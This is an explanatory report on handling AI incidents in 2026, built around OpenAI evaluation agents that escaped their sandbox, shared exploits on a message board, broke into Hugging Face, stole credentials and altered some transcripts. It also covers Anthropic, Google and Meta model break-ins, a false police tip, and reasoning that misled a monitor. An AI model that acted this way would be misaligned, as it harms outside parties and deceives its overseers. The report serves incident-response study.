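# The first hours of a serious AI incident and who must talk to whom

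## What is a serious AI incident, and who is involved in the first hours?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside the limits its operator set. The operator is whoever is running the system at the time, either the developer that trained the model or a business that rents access to it. Incident response means stopping the event, finding its cause and repairing the damage. Incident reporting means notifying an authority, either voluntarily or because the law requires it. Cybersecurity teams have practised both for decades, but both are new for AI systems, and in 2026 developers and governments were still working out basics such as who should call whom.

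On 19 July 2026, a security tool at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, flagged unusual activity in the company's research systems. Nobody yet knew the cause. In the first hours of 20 July, responders were ending processes and removing 22 administrator accounts that AI models had created. Three days earlier, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish models and datasets, which had just announced a break-in. OpenAI asked, as an ordinary customer, whether the intruder had touched its data. Each company held evidence that the other needed, and when they compared the credentials (passwords and access keys) from their investigations on 20 July, they found that they matched. OpenAI later explained in its technical report that the intruder was a group of its own models under test.

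### Kinds of incident

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* contains the most precise US definitions. NIST (the federal standards institute), NSA (the signals intelligence agency) and CISA (the civilian cyber defence agency) published its ten voluntary practices in October 2026. US agencies now write "super intelligence", or SI, where most others write "advanced AI", so their full term for the central idea is "SI control incident".

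A control incident happens when one or more AI agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take, and those actions break the policies, controls or security measures that the operator uses to limit the task or keep people in charge. These limits may be explicit or implicit. An agent is a model plus the software that lets it act by itself toward a goal, for instance by running commands or sending messages. An incident can happen in training, testing or ordinary use, and it counts even if it affects nobody outside the company.

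"Nobody" includes attackers. In a prompt injection attack, someone might hide an order in a web page that the agent reads and obeys. The agencies treat the agent's resulting actions as instructed, so those actions do not make the event a control incident.

A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. On 8 May 2026, an OpenAI agent tried and failed to break through to the internet because it could not complete a spreadsheet task offline. That looks like a near miss, and a useful one to have caught, since other agents succeeded on 26 May. However, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents, and notes that there was no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025.

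The older term "cybersecurity incident" is defined in federal law. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) uses that definition, which covers any event that, without lawful authority, harms or is about to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or of a computer system, or that violates the law or certain security and use policies.

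The agencies call an event a control incident when an AI system is the source of the trouble, and a cybersecurity incident when the target is a computer system or the information on it. A single event can meet both definitions, as the Hugging Face break-in did. OpenAI had a control incident because its agents had left their test environment without being asked to, and Hugging Face had a cybersecurity incident because an intruder had got into its production systems.

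*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) gives an example of an event that was only a control incident. In a test at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a model was asked to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August 2026. The model did not hack the website, but it had plainly gone outside the exercise. The department processed none of the applications and reported no compromise of its systems.

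The federal definition of a cybersecurity incident also covers violations of "acceptable use policies", and a program that files sham applications on a government website may well commit one. Read literally, the older definition could therefore cover much of what the new one does. Distinguishing the two is still useful in practice because it gives responders a reason to look for a cause inside the AI system as well as for an intruder.

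Definitions based on harm classify the same events differently. At a NIST workshop in May 2026, Raunak and Cihon proposed two categories in *AI Incident Management* (2026): attacks on AI systems, such as the theft of a model, and "AI-induced" incidents, in which the development, use or malfunction of a system caused harm. The visa applications were a control incident on any reading, but they were AI-induced only if an unprocessed form counts as harm. The reverse applies when a chatbot helps someone make a bioweapon. The harm could be enormous, but it is not a control incident because the model did what a person told it to do.

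None of these definitions specifies when an incident is *serious*. The three agencies write that severity depends on factors such as what the agent did and how far it affected internal or outside systems. They ask each company to set its own scoring and leave shared severity scores to future work. So in the first hours, a few people at one company have to judge from partial facts whether an incident is serious. They may be just as unsure what type of incident it is. Whether an event is a control incident depends on whether anybody instructed the agent, which responders are often still trying to find out. Nelson and colleagues write that in ordinary cybersecurity, too, a suspicious event often needs further analysis before anyone can say that an incident has occurred.

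### Who holds which part of the answer

The table shows each party's typical position when the first alert comes in. Real cases vary, and one organisation can fill two roles.

| Party | What it usually knows at the start | What it can do at once |
|---|---|---|
| Developer: trains the model | The model's task, its logs, and which systems it could reach | Stop the model, revoke its credentials, preserve evidence |
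| Cloud provider: rents out the computers on which the model runs | Activity across many customers, but seldom the purpose of a given job | Cut connections or switch off services, as far as its contract allows |
| Business customer: uses the model in its own work or products | What the agent did inside the customer's systems | Switch the agent off and withdraw its access |
| Affected party: suffers the effects | The damage, often without its source | Close the gap, replace stolen credentials, warn its own users |
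| Outside evaluator: tests or reviews the model | How the model behaved in earlier tests | Help to interpret the behaviour; it can rarely stop anything |
| Cyber agency | Reports from other victims and known methods of attack | Advise, help victims and warn others |
| AI regulator | Little beyond what companies report | Ask questions; its further powers depend on the law |
| Police | Complaints from the public | Open a criminal investigation |

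Within the developer, the people who know most about an incident often lack the authority to make major decisions about it. In the usual division of roles that Nelson and colleagues describe, incident handlers confirm that something is wrong and limit the damage, but the decision to shut down or rebuild a critical service may belong to the company's leadership. An engineer who sees an alert at two in the morning may therefore need to wake someone with that authority before shutting down a critical service.

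Cloud providers can be the first to notice an incident because they can compare events across their customers. Nelson and colleagues want the contract to settle in advance whether a provider may act alone, for example by deactivating a service to contain an incident. Without such a clause, a provider that sees strange traffic at night has to find the customer's responder before acting.

The OpenAI case also involved organisations that don't fit neatly into any of the rows. Agents had exploited a flaw in software from the company JFrog, which had to reproduce the problem and fix it. The agents had also stored stolen credentials in an account on another firm's storage service. OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike for the investigation, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to review how the models had behaved.

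Existing government plans are designed for conventional cyberattacks. In its draft update of the national cyber incident response plan, CISA (2025) sets out four lines of effort. Asset response helps victims protect and restore their systems, threat response pursues whoever is behind the attack, intelligence support supplies the wider picture, and affected entity response is the victim's own effort to keep operating. Threat response fits a control incident awkwardly, because the source of the break-in is a model in some company's data centre. The quickest way to stop it may be to call that company, if somebody knows which one it is.

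Even the private parties' responsibilities to one another are still unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) is a bulletin on a meeting of more than 400 participants. It lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers (businesses that put a model to use) and users among the matters that still need clarifying.

### Four moments, and why deadlines differ

An incident begins, someone notices it, someone understands its cause, and others learn of it. These four moments are easy to confuse, but weeks can separate them. In July 2026 an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia Police Department. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the department in early October. Hoefer recounts that the police criticised a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting it. Nearly all of that time passed before anyone at Anthropic noticed anything,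 so a stricter deadline for reporting after detection would have changed little.

The moments also come at different times for different parties. OpenAI's agents reached the internet on 8 July and had broken into parts of Hugging Face's production systems by 13 July. Hugging Face had noticed by 16 July, when it announced the break-in. OpenAI's alert came on 19 July. OpenAI found the connection and told Hugging Face on 20 July, then told the public on 21 July.

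These dates show what a change of starting point does to a deadline. A reporting window is the time that a rule allows between a starting event and the report. Take a window of 72 hours, purely as an illustration, and apply it to OpenAI:

- If the clock starts when the event begins, on 8 July, the report is due on 11 July, eight days before the alert. No company could comply with such a rule except by luck.
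- If it starts when the company notices, on 19 July, the report is due on 22 July.
- If it starts when the company understands the cause, on 20 July, the report is due on 23 July.

The last two dates are only a day apart because OpenAI found the connection quickly. If an investigation takes a month, a clock that starts when the company understands the incident gives it an extra month, so the slowest investigators get the most time. Starting the clock when the company notices a problem avoids this, but "noticing" needs a definition. On 27 June, three weeks before the July alert, OpenAI's responders had already traced odd activity to agents in the same cybersecurity evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that the test need not stop. OpenAI writes that in early July the significance of the agents' communications was still not apparent to the leaders in charge of incident response. If a rule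 starts the clock when "the company" becomes aware, a lawyer could defend several different dates.

Developers have an argument for later reporting deadlines. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns against timelines that leave no room for thorough analysis. The Forum is an industry body whose members would have to file the reports, but the worry is fair, because a hurried report may name the wrong cause. One remedy is to send a short early warning before anyone knows the cause, and fuller reports later.

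The Forum also distinguishes reporting from response, which people can confuse when they face a deadline. Reporting is one-way communication to an authority within a set period. Response requires the company's teams and the people affected to exchange information in real time. On 20 July, Hugging Face needed to know which credentials the agents held, and it would not have learned this from a report sent to a regulator.

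### The stages of response

The three agencies sort their practices into five stages. Preparing means limiting what agents can reach, building ways to stop them, and rehearsing. Detecting means watching for unexpected activity and checking that the monitoring works. Responding means preserving and analysing evidence while shutting down the unwanted activity. Recovering means verifying and strengthening containment, the measures that stop an incident from spreading, before agents run again. Reporting means coordinating with affected parties, notifying government and informing the public.

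Reporting comes last on that list, but in practice it has to start before the earlier steps are finished. Nelson and colleagues observe that recovery, which once took a day or two, now often takes weeks or months, and they treat notification as part of detecting, responding and recovering. OpenAI's responders were still cutting off access on 20 July when the company told Hugging Face what it had found. OpenAI did not stop all training and use of the main model involved until 25 July.

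## What happened in the first days of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident?

In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an AI agent must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI left out the filters that block such work in its public products. It intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated computer without direct internet access. The agents still had to install software, so they could reach Artifactory, a JFrog program that OpenAI ran on its own network to store software packages.

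Most of what the public knows about the following weeks comes from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. News stories date a few events differently, but that report is the better guide because OpenAI had the logs and timed many events to the minute (in UTC).

### 4 to 7 July: an outage, a repair and a restart

Late on 4 July, agents overloaded the Artifactory server and it went down. Monitoring raised an alert the next day, and responders found that agents had also taken administrator control of the server and created their own user account. The responders took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running about five and a half hours after they opened a security incident. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July and restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

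The repair was fast, but the leaders in charge of the response did not know what the agents had been using the server for. Since May, agents in separate runs had been using it as a message board, at first to ask for a missing file and later to share ways of reaching the internet. At least two groups inside OpenAI knew about the message board. An internal team had seen an agent use it in late May, and had also seen agents on the internet without permission. The on-call staff who handled the alert of 27 June had found it too.

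The rebuild wiped the board, which OpenAI's summary of its findings, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), describes as a side effect of the repair. Agents were back on the internet at 00:06 on 8 July, and by that afternoon they had started a new board.

### 8 to 13 July: the break-in

Over the next few days, agents searched for anything that might help them pass the test. They found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the public internet and used them, along with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to get into its production servers on 11 July. By 13 July they had run commands on 41 of those servers, collected credentials for several internal systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

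Hugging Face's technical timeline of the attack covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, and puts the intruder inside its systems for roughly two and a half days. Its starting date is earlier than OpenAI's but does not contradict it, because Hugging Face worked from logs on an outside sandbox. The agents were already active on such a machine, rented by a customer of the cloud company Modal, two days before they broke into Hugging Face.

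OpenAI did not notice any of this. It had monitors that checked a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run them on these evaluations. Four people familiar with the company's testing told Reuters, according to CTech, that it often runs several evaluations at once, each producing data too fast for employees to follow every system in real time.

Hugging Face detected the attack, but accounts differ on when. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection to "earlier this week", which would mean Monday 13 July at the earliest. But Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a Wall Street Journal story, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. If the attack ended on 13 July, the detection was on Saturday 11 July. OpenAI's technical report gives no date that would settle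 this. Either way, the weekend seems to have been a weak point. Hugging Face writes that it has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

There is also no sign that OpenAI decided to stop the attack. Many of the agents' runs ended at the same moment early on 12 July, and outside investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on 13 July.

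### 16 July: a public notice with no culprit

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure. It did not know which model had powered the agents, and thought it could be either a commercial model with its safeguards broken or a freely available one. It advised users to replace their access tokens and had already reported the break-in to law enforcement, which CTech, citing Reuters, identifies as the FBI. Hugging Face had therefore reported a control incident at OpenAI to the police, as a crime by unknown attackers, before OpenAI's own security team had recognised the incident.

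OpenAI came forward within a week of that report. It was then unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had meant no harm.

Hugging Face's notice included one good clue, that the attacker's software appeared to build on a framework for security research by AI agents. OpenAI had restarted a large security test with AI agents nine days earlier, and knew that agents in that test had just taken over one of its servers. Nothing on the public record suggests that anyone at OpenAI connected the notice to the test that week.

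#### The commercial models that would not read the logs

Hugging Face's responders needed to go through a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what the intruder had done, and they wanted AI models to read it. They first sent the material to leading commercial models, which Tom's Hardware identifies as Anthropic's Fable 5 and an earlier Opus. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish defenders from attackers.

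Hugging Face turned instead to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai that anyone can download and run on their own machines. Hugging Face writes that the analysis then took hours, where such work would usually take days, so the refusals do not seem to have delayed it much. Running the model in-house also kept the stolen credentials in the log on the company's own systems, a benefit it had not planned for.

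Hugging Face is unusually well placed to do this because open models are its business and it has the hardware and staff to run a large one at short notice. A hospital or a small software firm might have been unable to do the same. Hugging Face advises organisations to choose and vet their own model before an incident, but says it is not arguing against safety measures on commercial models. OpenAI responded by admitting Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders fuller use of its models' security capabilities. This is sensible, but it can help in the first hours only if the victim enrolled before the attack.

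### 17 to 20 July: two investigations of one event

OpenAI made its enquiry as a Hugging Face customer on 17 July, according to the technical report. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates it to 16 July, citing an OpenAI talk at a security conference in August. The two companies were now in touch, but OpenAI was asking as a possible victim, and no public account records it mentioning that its own agents had taken over a server two weeks before.

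Meanwhile, agents were still active inside OpenAI and were now targeting the company's own research systems. At 12:03 on Sunday 19 July, a security tool flagged unusual use of Artifactory credentials. OpenAI's list of events shows that at 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool itself. At 16:48, an agent created a new administrator account. Responders began to stop the active ExploitGym runs at 17:37. OpenAI describes this as "shortly after" looking into the alert, but it was five and a half hours after the tool raised it.

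OpenAI writes that this activity played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face, so the discovery of the break-in looks rather lucky. The alert concerned an attack on OpenAI, and the company learned of the attack on Hugging Face only by investigating further. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken far longer to learn what they had done, or might have heard it from someone else.

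On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in the outside storage account that the agents had been using, and contacted Hugging Face to have them replaced. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them because an intruder in its own systems had stolen them. It also said that the storage account and the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server appeared in its evidence. These three matches made coincidence implausible.

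The two companies needed to compare only a few credentials, an account name and a server name to see that they were investigating the same event. Neither had to hand over a log or explain a test. It is unclear from the public accounts when Hugging Face first noticed the server name, or whether an outsider could have recognised it as OpenAI's.

### 21 July: the public statement

The next day, OpenAI (2026) publicly attributed the break-in to GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", and called its findings preliminary. On 28 July it updated some of these findings, adding that the second model was a research prototype it had never meant to release. It also disclosed that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts in other evaluations. The owners of those services were also affected parties,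 and the public learned about them a week after it learned about Hugging Face.

OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face, the victim, as the Tom's Hardware headline reported. But the headline is misleading about the reason, because OpenAI itself didn't know for nearly all of that time.

Containment took longer than disclosure:

| Date (UTC) | What OpenAI stopped or removed |
|---|---|
| 19 July, 17:37 | Began stopping the active ExploitGym runs |
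| 20 July, first hours | Ended six processes ("pods") that models had created, disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that carried the message board, removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created |
| 20 July, later | Blocked ExploitGym from running at all, cut most network access from the research environment, closed off Artifactory |
| By 23 July | Reported all work with the main model's family shut down, locked away the model files |
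| 25 July | Stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it |
| 29 July | Found and shut down one more version from the same family, which had seen little use |

The last three rows are hard to reconcile. If all work with the model family had ended by 23 July, it is unclear what remained to stop on the 25th, and the technical report does not explain it. On 28 July, OpenAI said in a public update that it had deactivated the research prototype, but the next day responders found a closely related version still in service. Developers keep many saved copies of a model from different points in its training, and this discovery suggests that on 23 July OpenAI did not yet have a complete list of what was running.

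### What METR and Redwood Research found

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports on the outside review that OpenAI had invited. Two METR employees and one researcher from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at about $400,000. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and the contents of the main message board.

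About 1,200 agents had used that board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent did much of the organising and handed out hundreds of assignments. Incident responders would have achieved little by ending one agent's run, because the others could carry on from its notes.

The review differs from OpenAI's account on the purpose of the attack. OpenAI said on 21 July that the models were after the test's solutions, and its technical report still describes them as looking for solutions online. METR found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of setting up the board. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the automatic scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating, and they went into Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of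 the scorer made no such check. OpenAI's shorter summary, published on the same day as its technical report, largely agrees with METR. The first public explanation was therefore probably wrong about the motive, although it correctly named the models and the victim.

A second difference, which matters more in practice, concerns attempts by some agents to falsify the record of their own actions. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR found altered entries in at least 96 of the transcripts OpenAI had supplied, about 7% of the total. All of them were small trials, and METR saw no sign that the agents were trying to deceive people rather than the scorer. The two statements may refer to different logs. Responders would want to know which copies an agent could have changed, because they reconstruct an incident from records like these.

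METR acknowledges that its review has limits. OpenAI set the period to be examined (26 June to 13 July) and could remove non-public information from the text. METR says it has noted any omission that is important to its conclusions. The investigators had too much material to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They revised their findings substantially when OpenAI supplied more data on the second and third visits.

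OpenAI's detection and response were outside the agreed scope, which leaves the largest gap in the evidence about who knew what. Hugging Face can confirm the dates on which the two companies spoke, but only OpenAI has described what its staff saw in May and June and what its leaders did not know in July. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI's technical report also omits the instructions its researchers gave the agents. State investigators may learn more. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI over the incident in the last week of August, and other states asked it to preserve documents.

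### The activity of May

In September, it emerged that OpenAI's agents may have been active on Hugging Face two months before the July break-in. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found evidence that they had taken over two user accounts and sent oddly formatted files to the company's servers as early as 13 May. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters story, adds that other researchers who reviewed the evidence thought it looked like a search for a way in. They found no sign that it had succeeded, and neither they nor OpenAI found any link to the July break-in.

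OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the event of 13 May, which is partly true. Its technical report describes an agent that used one exposed Hugging Face credential that day to look for a missing file, and agents that used six more on 26 May. The researchers argued that the probing went beyond this description. OpenAI then privately notified Hugging Face of Wiedermann-Moeller's findings, four months after the event.

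Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's employees also learned of their agents' attack on RubyGems, a public library of software packages, only after an AI safety group called the Nightingale Collective had found it. OpenAI had searched its own records with help from outside security experts, but evidently had not found everything. A timeline that begins on 8 July is best read as covering one break-in, because the agents' activity against outside systems began well before then.

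Wiedermann-Moeller believes that catching the May activity could have prevented the July attack. Catching it might have shown OpenAI that its agents would use other people's credentials when they got stuck. But the agents on 13 May were in a training run that had permission to use the internet, while the July agents had to break out first. A narrow fix, such as blocking Hugging Face in that one training run, would not have closed the route used in July.

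### The call that could have changed the outcome

A call between the two companies could not have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI did not know that its agents were outside and Hugging Face did not know whose they were. But if the companies had compared account and server names in their conversation on 17 July instead of three days later, OpenAI could have limited the damage to itself by stopping its evaluations before the agents read those 956 secrets on 19 July.

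An internal call on 5 or 6 July might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. The leaders dealing with the outage knew that agents had seized a server. The team that had seen the message board in May, or the on-call staff who had found it on 27 June, could have told them about it. The leaders would then have learned that agents in separate runs were sharing their discoveries and that some had already reached the internet. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from runs that OpenAI launched from 7 July onwards, so keeping the evaluation switched off would have prevented this particular attack.

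There is reason to doubt that the leaders would have kept the test off. On 27 June, the on-call staff knew about the board and advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, the leaders knew that agents had taken administrator control of a server, but they allowed a restart within two days. OpenAI has not quite settled how to judge this. Its technical report says that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while its summary from the same day says they "should have".

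OpenAI now relies more on automated monitoring to raise the alarm. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team around 10 July, more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That estimate is probably too favourable, because OpenAI already knew what to look for and had tuned its monitors on this incident during the investigation. An alert also has to lead to a decision, and OpenAI has since told responders to pause an activity if they cannot quickly rule out a serious alarm. No such rule existed in early July, so whoever called the leaders about the message board would also have had to persuade them to keep the test switched off.

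## How long do AI incidents go unnoticed, and when are the people affected told?

OpenAI took nine days to learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face's production servers. That was quick compared with other incidents of 2026. Anthropic took more than two months to notice that one of its models had sent a false tip to the police, and at least six months to notice one of its models' break-ins.

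The table lists these incidents in the order they began. A figure in brackets is the time since the date in the previous column, unless the cell gives another starting point.

| Incident | Happened | Noticed by developer or tester | Affected party told | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6 | January | August (6 to 8 months) | Unknown, but by 9 September | 9 September |
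| Anthropic: three more break-ins | Earliest in April, one in June | 24 July (3 to 4 months after the earliest) | 27 July (3 days) | 30 July (3 days) |
| Google: break-ins at three companies | May | Unknown | Unknown | September (3 to 5 months after the event) |
| Anthropic: 20 visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Late September (4 to 5 months after the first) | 8 October (1 to 2½ weeks) | 9 October (1 day) |
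| OpenAI: Australian Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | Unknown, but by late August | Unknown (about a month after discovery) | About 24 September (14 weeks after the event) |
| Anthropic and OpenAI models tested by the UK AI Security Institute | July | Unknown | Unknown | 4 August (5 weeks or less after the event) |
| Anthropic: false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September (72 days) | 7 October (9 days) | 9 October (2 days) |
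| Meta: break-in at one company | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | About 6 August |

The Philadelphia tip is the only case with an exact date for every step. It went unnoticed for 72 of the 81 days before the police heard about it. The three rows on Anthropic's other incidents follow the same pattern, though their dates are less exact. The Medicare case is the main exception, because OpenAI knew about it for a month before telling the Australian government.

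### How the break-ins came to light

Anthropic searched for break-ins because OpenAI had just announced one. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the search began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's statement. Staff reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. They stopped all cybersecurity tests on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day.

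All three happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the security start-up that built the tests.

In the first incident, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website, and Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs. It reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the second, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public library most Python programmers use to install software. Fifteen real systems ran the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's infrastructure. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application,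 but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

None of the three victims had alerted Anthropic. Anthropic reached two of them on 27 July, and neither had detected anything. It was still trying to reach the third when it published its report.

The first search also missed a case. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR to review, Anthropic found a set of runs with internet access that the search had not included. One of these runs contained the January break-in. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, as it reported on 9 September. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and a Claude model reviewed those. The search found the same four break-ins and nothing else as severe.

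Less is known about the Meta and Google incidents. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) records that Irregular was running the tests in both cases. Meta said a "misconfiguration" had let its model onto the internet, and Irregular linked this to the problem Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. Google's Gemini guessed a password at one company and found credentials for two others in a public repository. Google confirmed this only after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal.

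Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public. The break-ins were in May and the confirmation came in September, so they are probably counting from when Google discovered the break-ins, which would have been around July. If so, Google took a long time both to notice the break-ins and to disclose them.

### Cases found by testers, outsiders and later reviews

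Government testers were faster in the one case where they ran the tests themselves. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, which evaluates advanced models for the British government, reported on tests it had run in July. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the institute documented 17 attempts by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to compromise real people and organisations. The models had invented identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and had sent deceptive emails. The institute worked with GitHub to clean up and notify the users involved, which the developers would otherwise have had to do.

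The institute had far fewer runs to search than Anthropic did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the institute's 43 runs of Mythos 5. In Anthropic's first search, the break-ins were in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500.

The visa applications and the false tip surfaced together in late September. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) attributes their discovery to a review of transcripts. It is a thin source, but its account fits the rest of the record. The State Department's dates come from *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), whose headline refers to the administration's response that such reports are "not optional". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations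 and internal use* (2026) names few of the organisations involved, partly at their request, and describes the real-world impact as minimal.

Outside researchers also found at least one case. ABC News reports that in September the research lab Transluce announced that agents that appeared to be OpenAI's had tried and failed to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. OpenAI disclosed the same day that its agents had used several US government websites in unexpected ways.

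### Why an unwanted action looks ordinary

A capture-the-flag test is supposed to produce a log full of attacks. An attack on a real company has the same steps as an attack on a fictional one, and the main difference is who owns the target. A reviewer who does not check who owns it will mistake a real attack for part of the test.

A model's written reasoning can mislead a monitor that reads it. Mythos 5 repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. When Anthropic later tested a new monitor that reads such reasoning, the monitor missed the PyPI attack because the reasoning led it to judge that nothing real was at stake, though it caught the other incidents. Another new set of monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught this behaviour, but Anthropic tested them on attacks it had already studied.

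The affected party also sees little unusual activity. Someone who logs in with a guessed or stolen password looks much like a legitimate user. A form submitted by a model looks like one submitted by a person, and police tip lines get many useless messages. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the tip, in which the model claimed to recall seeing someone who matched "the description" near the scene. The police website flagged it as spam and never forwarded it to homicide investigators. That limited the harm, but it also meant nobody had a reason to ask who had sent the tip.

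The tip also broke no explicit rule. The model was making up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. Anthropic had told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to send forms. A monitor that compared the model's actions with its written instructions might not have flagged the tip.

Sometimes the organisation that detects a problem isn't the one that needs to investigate it. PyPI's security systems automatically removed the malicious package after about an hour online. To PyPI, it looked like ordinary malware from a new account. Anthropic learned of it only through its own search in July.

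### Why the searches found so many cases at once

The evidence for these incidents had been in stored logs for weeks or months. Once other developers knew from OpenAI's announcement what specifically to look for, they found months of cases in a few days. The disclosures therefore cluster between July and October mostly because that is when developers discovered the incidents, which go back to January.

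One fault at a shared supplier also looked like several separate faults. Irregular ran the tests behind all four of Anthropic's break-ins and those at Meta and Google. A problem in one supplier's test environment can give models from several developers internet access, and no developer will see the pattern in its own logs. Only Irregular could have connected the cases, and Anthropic told it on 27 July, the same day it told the victims.

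The number of incidents explains much of the rest. In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of them. In one set of tests, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs, a rate that would produce 1,500 attempts in 100,000 runs. Those tests could not be solved without escaping, so ordinary use should produce far fewer. The tens of thousands of incidents include failed attempts and tests meant to provoke bad behaviour, so the total overstates the number of break-ins. Most of the incidents are not known to have harmed anyone.

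A search that finds nothing rules out only the kind of incident the developer looked for, in the logs it searched. Anthropic announced on 9 September that 481 million transcripts contained no further break-ins of similar severity, and 19 days later it found the false police tip. The discovery doesn't contradict the announcement, because Anthropic regards the tip as much less severe than a break-in, and the tip's transcript may not have been among those searched.

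### Would voluntary targets have helped?

In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six incidents and adopted voluntary targets of six and twelve business days for reporting. The table allows a test from the day of detection, the earliest workable starting point, to two possible end points, the day the affected party heard and the day the public did:

- Anthropic told the victims of its three break-ins, or tried to, after one business day and published after four. That is within both targets.
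- It told the Philadelphia police after seven business days, and the public heard after nine. That misses the shorter target and meets the longer one.
- The visa applications took between six and 13 business days to reach the State Department, depending on which day in late September Anthropic found them.
- OpenAI took about a month to tell Australia about the Medicare portal, or roughly 21 business days, and would have missed both.

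The targets would have made a difference in the Australian case. Fischer and Presta recount that OpenAI eventually gave notice by emailing a general public inbox. The company later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. Mills reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also admitted that the wider review of its agents' behaviour had been slower than the company wanted.

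Reporting quickly can lead to mistakes, as Anthropic's July report illustrates. Anthropic published it four business days after the discovery. The report missed the January break-in and described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models had been reckless and had reasoned with a bias towards carrying on. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed. But the July report correctly stated that someone had been in the victims' systems, and the victims needed to know that then. This favours sending a short warning early and explaining the incident later.

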